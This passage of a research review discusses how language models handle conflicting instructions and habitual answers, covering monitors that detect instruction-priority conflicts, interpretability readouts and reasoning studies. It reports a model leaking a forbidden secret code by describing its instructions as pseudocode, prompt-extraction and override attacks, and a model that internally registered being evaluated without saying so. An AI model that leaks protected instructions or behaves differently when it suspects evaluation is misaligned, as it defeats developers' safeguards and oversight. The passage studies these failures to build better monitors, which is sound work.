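They built two monitors on this ability. The input monitor checks for a conflict while the model is writing its response. If it finds one, the system discards the response and starts again with a warning. The output monitor checks the complete draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a higher-priority instruction. The table shows how often each monitor detected a real conflict and how often it gave a false alarm on a compatible request.

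| Model and task | Input monitor: detected | Input monitor: false alarms | Output monitor: detected | Output monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, rules | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rules | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3, rules | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
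| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

The rules covered things like format and forbidden words. The safety conflicts involved attempts to extract protected text or override a protective instruction. Warnings that a judge considered defensible don't count as false alarms.

When conflicts are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If one request in 100 contained a rule conflict, Claude's input monitor would detect about 98 of the 100 conflicts in 10,000 requests and give about 1,200 false alarms. Gemma's would detect nearly all 100 and give about 20 false alarms. With the input monitor, Gemma's success rate on compatible requests fell from 98.4% to 97.9%, but this small drop may not hold for a model that raises many more false alarms. The input monitor increased Gemma's median response time by 17%, and the output monitor increased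 it by 48%.

The output monitor reduced rule violations by 81% to 99% across the three models. A fixed reminder to respect the order of priority also reduced them sharply, without detecting anything, so some of the monitor's benefit may come from repeating the rule shortly before the model responds.

To find out why models broke the rules, Kariyappa and Suh had a language model examine the models' written reasoning. In longer conversations, Gemma and Qwen3.6 increasingly failed to mention the developer's instruction, which looks more like a failure of recall than of control. In most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety failures, the model reached the right decision in its reasoning but went against it in its response. In one safety example, the developer had forbidden a model to reveal a secret code. The model noted the ban in its reasoning, but in its response it described its instructions as pseudocode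 and included the code. Failures like these fit the suppression view better, although written reasoning may leave out much of what determines a response.

A system can detect a conflict and still respond badly to it. When another model kept adjusting its attacks, the input monitor reduced their success by 56% for Gemma and 45% for GPT-5.3, but it had detected the conflict in almost all the attacks that still succeeded.

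He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, found a similar gap without any attacker. They wrote requests with incompatible demands, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When asked whether a request contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When asked to carry out requests with one or two conflicts, it told the user about them only 45% of the time. GPT-4o scored 84.9% on detection but responded without mentioning the conflict in 97.5% of cases. The models weren't asked to point out conflicts, so some of these omissions may reflect a tendency to do as asked.

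### A separate monitor

Some systems use a separate component as the monitor. Taylor Webb and others designed a planning system, loosely modelled on the prefrontal cortex, in which a language model plays several roles. In a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, one module proposes a move and another checks it against the rules, sending illegal moves back with feedback. Because this monitor checks moves against the rules and does not measure how strongly two moves compete, it can reject an illegal move that the first module proposed with full confidence.

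The same approach could work for the altered riddle, where a checker could compare the answer "the surgeon is his mother" with the riddle's statement that the surgeon is his father. It is less useful for the Java Trench question, because the question states no rule that excludes the Pacific and a checker built on the same model might share the association that produced the error.

### Reading competing answers before the output

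To catch that kind of error, a monitor would have to detect that both oceans are active before the model settles on one. One possible tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If such a lens gave "Indian Ocean" and "Pacific Ocean" activities of 0.8 and 0.9, their conflict would be 0.72, even if the final probabilities were 0.04 and 0.95. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have not presented the lens as a conflict monitor, and before using it as one, researchers would have to show that its readings predict errors.

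*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another Anthropic method, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

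Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors that read a model's internal activity are becoming more urgent, because more capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These monitors are meant to catch misaligned behaviour, a broader problem than factual errors. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. As this ability grows, a monitor that checked only a model's written thinking for conflict would miss more cases.

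### Conflict tasks in larger models

A monitor is useful only if the extra reasoning it calls for resolves the conflict. Despite its title, *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* does not show whether it does, because "computation" there means the number of parameters in a model, not how long the model reasons.

The study used 4,410 tasks to test 47 models that accept images. The tasks included Stroop and flanker tasks, photographs with misleading labels (such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard"), and animals shown in the wrong habitat. Average accuracy was 85% when the two sources of information agreed and 57% when they conflicted. The size of the effect on particular tasks is unclear, because the drop on flanker-style tasks is given as over 40 percentage points in the text but 1 to 4 in a table. On the standard Stroop and flanker tasks, conflict impaired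 small models much more than large ones.

The researchers also used harder, "squared" tasks, which Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier given to 108 models in *Machine Psychophysics*. In the squared Stroop task, the model sees a coloured word and must choose, from two other coloured words, the one whose meaning matches the first word's ink. If the first word is RED in blue ink, the right option could be BLUE in red ink and the wrong one RED in blue ink. Small models guessed. Large models did better than chance when everything matched, but worse than chance when everything conflicted.

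People show a similar dip when they have to respond within about 400 milliseconds, and they recover with more time. The researchers therefore treat a model's size as the counterpart of a person's processing time, and the dip as a sign of real interference. A simpler explanation is that the models ignore the instruction and pick the option that looks most like the first word. This would make them right whenever everything matched and wrong whenever everything conflicted, and a large model may be better at this matching than a small one.

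Unlike the Stroop network, which has task units, none of the models has a part that its developers built for control. If large models do resolve the ordinary conflicts, they must have learned to do this in training, which weakens the case that control requires a separate module. But larger models can also differ from smaller ones in their training, so comparing them does not show what happens when the same model generates more reasoning.

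### Why thinking helps with simple facts

*Thinking to Recall* makes that comparison with models whose thinking can be switched on and off. To test whether the content of the thinking matters, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, two sets of short factual questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation itself was useful. However, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified declined once the filler grew much beyond 2,000 tokens.

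Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler seems to bring most of the improvement when the model gets a single try. The content of the thinking mattered more when the researchers allowed up to 100 tries and counted a question as solved if any succeeded. Filler then fell short of real thinking. A short list of related facts from the thinking recovered most of the gain, even with thinking switched off and after the researchers had removed statements that gave away the answer.

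In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". When given a list of the other kings from its own thinking, it correctly named Birendra. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The wrong answer changed between attempts, so the example shows little sign of a single dominant response. The researchers compare the effect to priming in human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

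Thinking can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, against 26% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. A gap remained between different attempts at the same question, so the tendency of hard questions to produce both false facts and wrong answers doesn't fully explain it.

Choosing only attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The researchers checked each fact by giving the same model web search, and a system with web search could often just look up the answer.

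Longer reasoning may also reduce overconfidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems that have several solutions. After short reasoning, models found few of the solutions but were confident they had found them all. With longer reasoning, they found more and were less confident. Telling the models that had reasoned briefly to reconsider seldom helped, so a monitor that only prompts a model to reconsider may not achieve much. As with simple facts, though, longer reasoning may have worked by finding more answers rather than by suppressing a wrong one.

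### Reasoning back to the familiar problem

The altered riddle and similar puzzles reduce the role of recall, because the prompt contains the information that should determine the answer. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 164 such problems by changing well-known puzzles and competition mathematics problems to require different solutions. One puzzle resembled Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem but said the rabbits were permanently infertile. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth. In another case, a model treated the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi as a typo.

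To separate misunderstanding from habit, the researchers had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning reflected the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy among the attempts that passed this test:

accuracy after noting the condition = right answers that noted it / all answers that noted it

The table compares Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on it, on altered problems from two mathematics collections.

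| | Noted the condition | Right overall | Right after noting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problems: Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 46% | 59% |
| AIME problems: QwQ-32B | 82% | 42% | 49% |
| MATH500 problems: Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 41% | 56% |
| MATH500 problems: QwQ-32B | 71% | 35% | 48% |

The reasoning model noted the condition at least as often but was less likely to reach the right answer after doing so. The suppression view would predict this if training had strengthened the familiar solution more than the model's control over it. The differences of 8 to 10 points are uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points and the AIME set has only 34 problems.

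Jang and colleagues also measured the share of reasoning paragraphs that resembled the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, then fell steeply. In the reasoning models' failed attempts, the share grew as the reasoning went on. Each paragraph that follows the familiar solution becomes part of the text the model continues from, which could make the model more likely to keep following that solution. The model may also have settled on the familiar solution early and only spelled it out in the later paragraphs.

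These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may handle altered problems much better. On the car wash question, thinking corrected the answers of most of the GPT models in chorrocks' informal test but not those of Qwen3-8B in Jo's experiment. A monitor that triggers more thinking when it detects conflict would have helped most of those GPT models but wasted computation on Qwen3-8B.

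### How to tell better control from better recall

Thinking could correct an error by improving either recall or control, so a correction does not by itself favour the suppression view. In that view's formula, the right answer is more likely than the wrong one if its support *r* plus the help from control *c* exceeds the habit's strength *h*. Suppose *h* is 5, *r* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the wrong answer is ahead by 2. Thinking could add 4 to *r* by helping the model recall the fact, or add 4 to *c* by helping it apply a rule. Either change puts the right answer ahead by 2, with a probability of 88%. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered far more of the facts a model had stored than of those it had not, but this also fits both explanations.

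A more informative experiment would start with the model's thinking turned off. Researchers would block the first token of each wrong answer and sort the errors by whether the right answer comes out instead. They would then ask the original questions again with thinking turned on. If thinking works purely as control, it should correct mainly the errors that blocking also corrected. If it improves recall, it should correct many of the others too.

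The two groups of errors would have to start equally far from the right answer, because a right answer ranked second is often nearly as probable as the top one, and almost any help could correct the error. Researchers could compare only errors in which the right answer began with about the same probability. They could also test filler text as well as real reasoning, to measure the effect of extra computation alone.

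Researchers could also test questions that contain their own answer, such as altered riddles and redefined words. They could vary the strength of the habit and measure how far thinking moves the margin between the right and habitual answers. If thinking mainly strengthens control when conflict is high, as conflict-monitoring theory suggests, the margin should move further for stronger habits. Accuracy alone could mislead because moving the margin by 2 can raise accuracy from 12% to 50% or from 73% to 95%, depending on where the margin starts. The test would also need the original riddles, where the habitual answer is right, to check whether thinking simply steers the model away from familiar answers.
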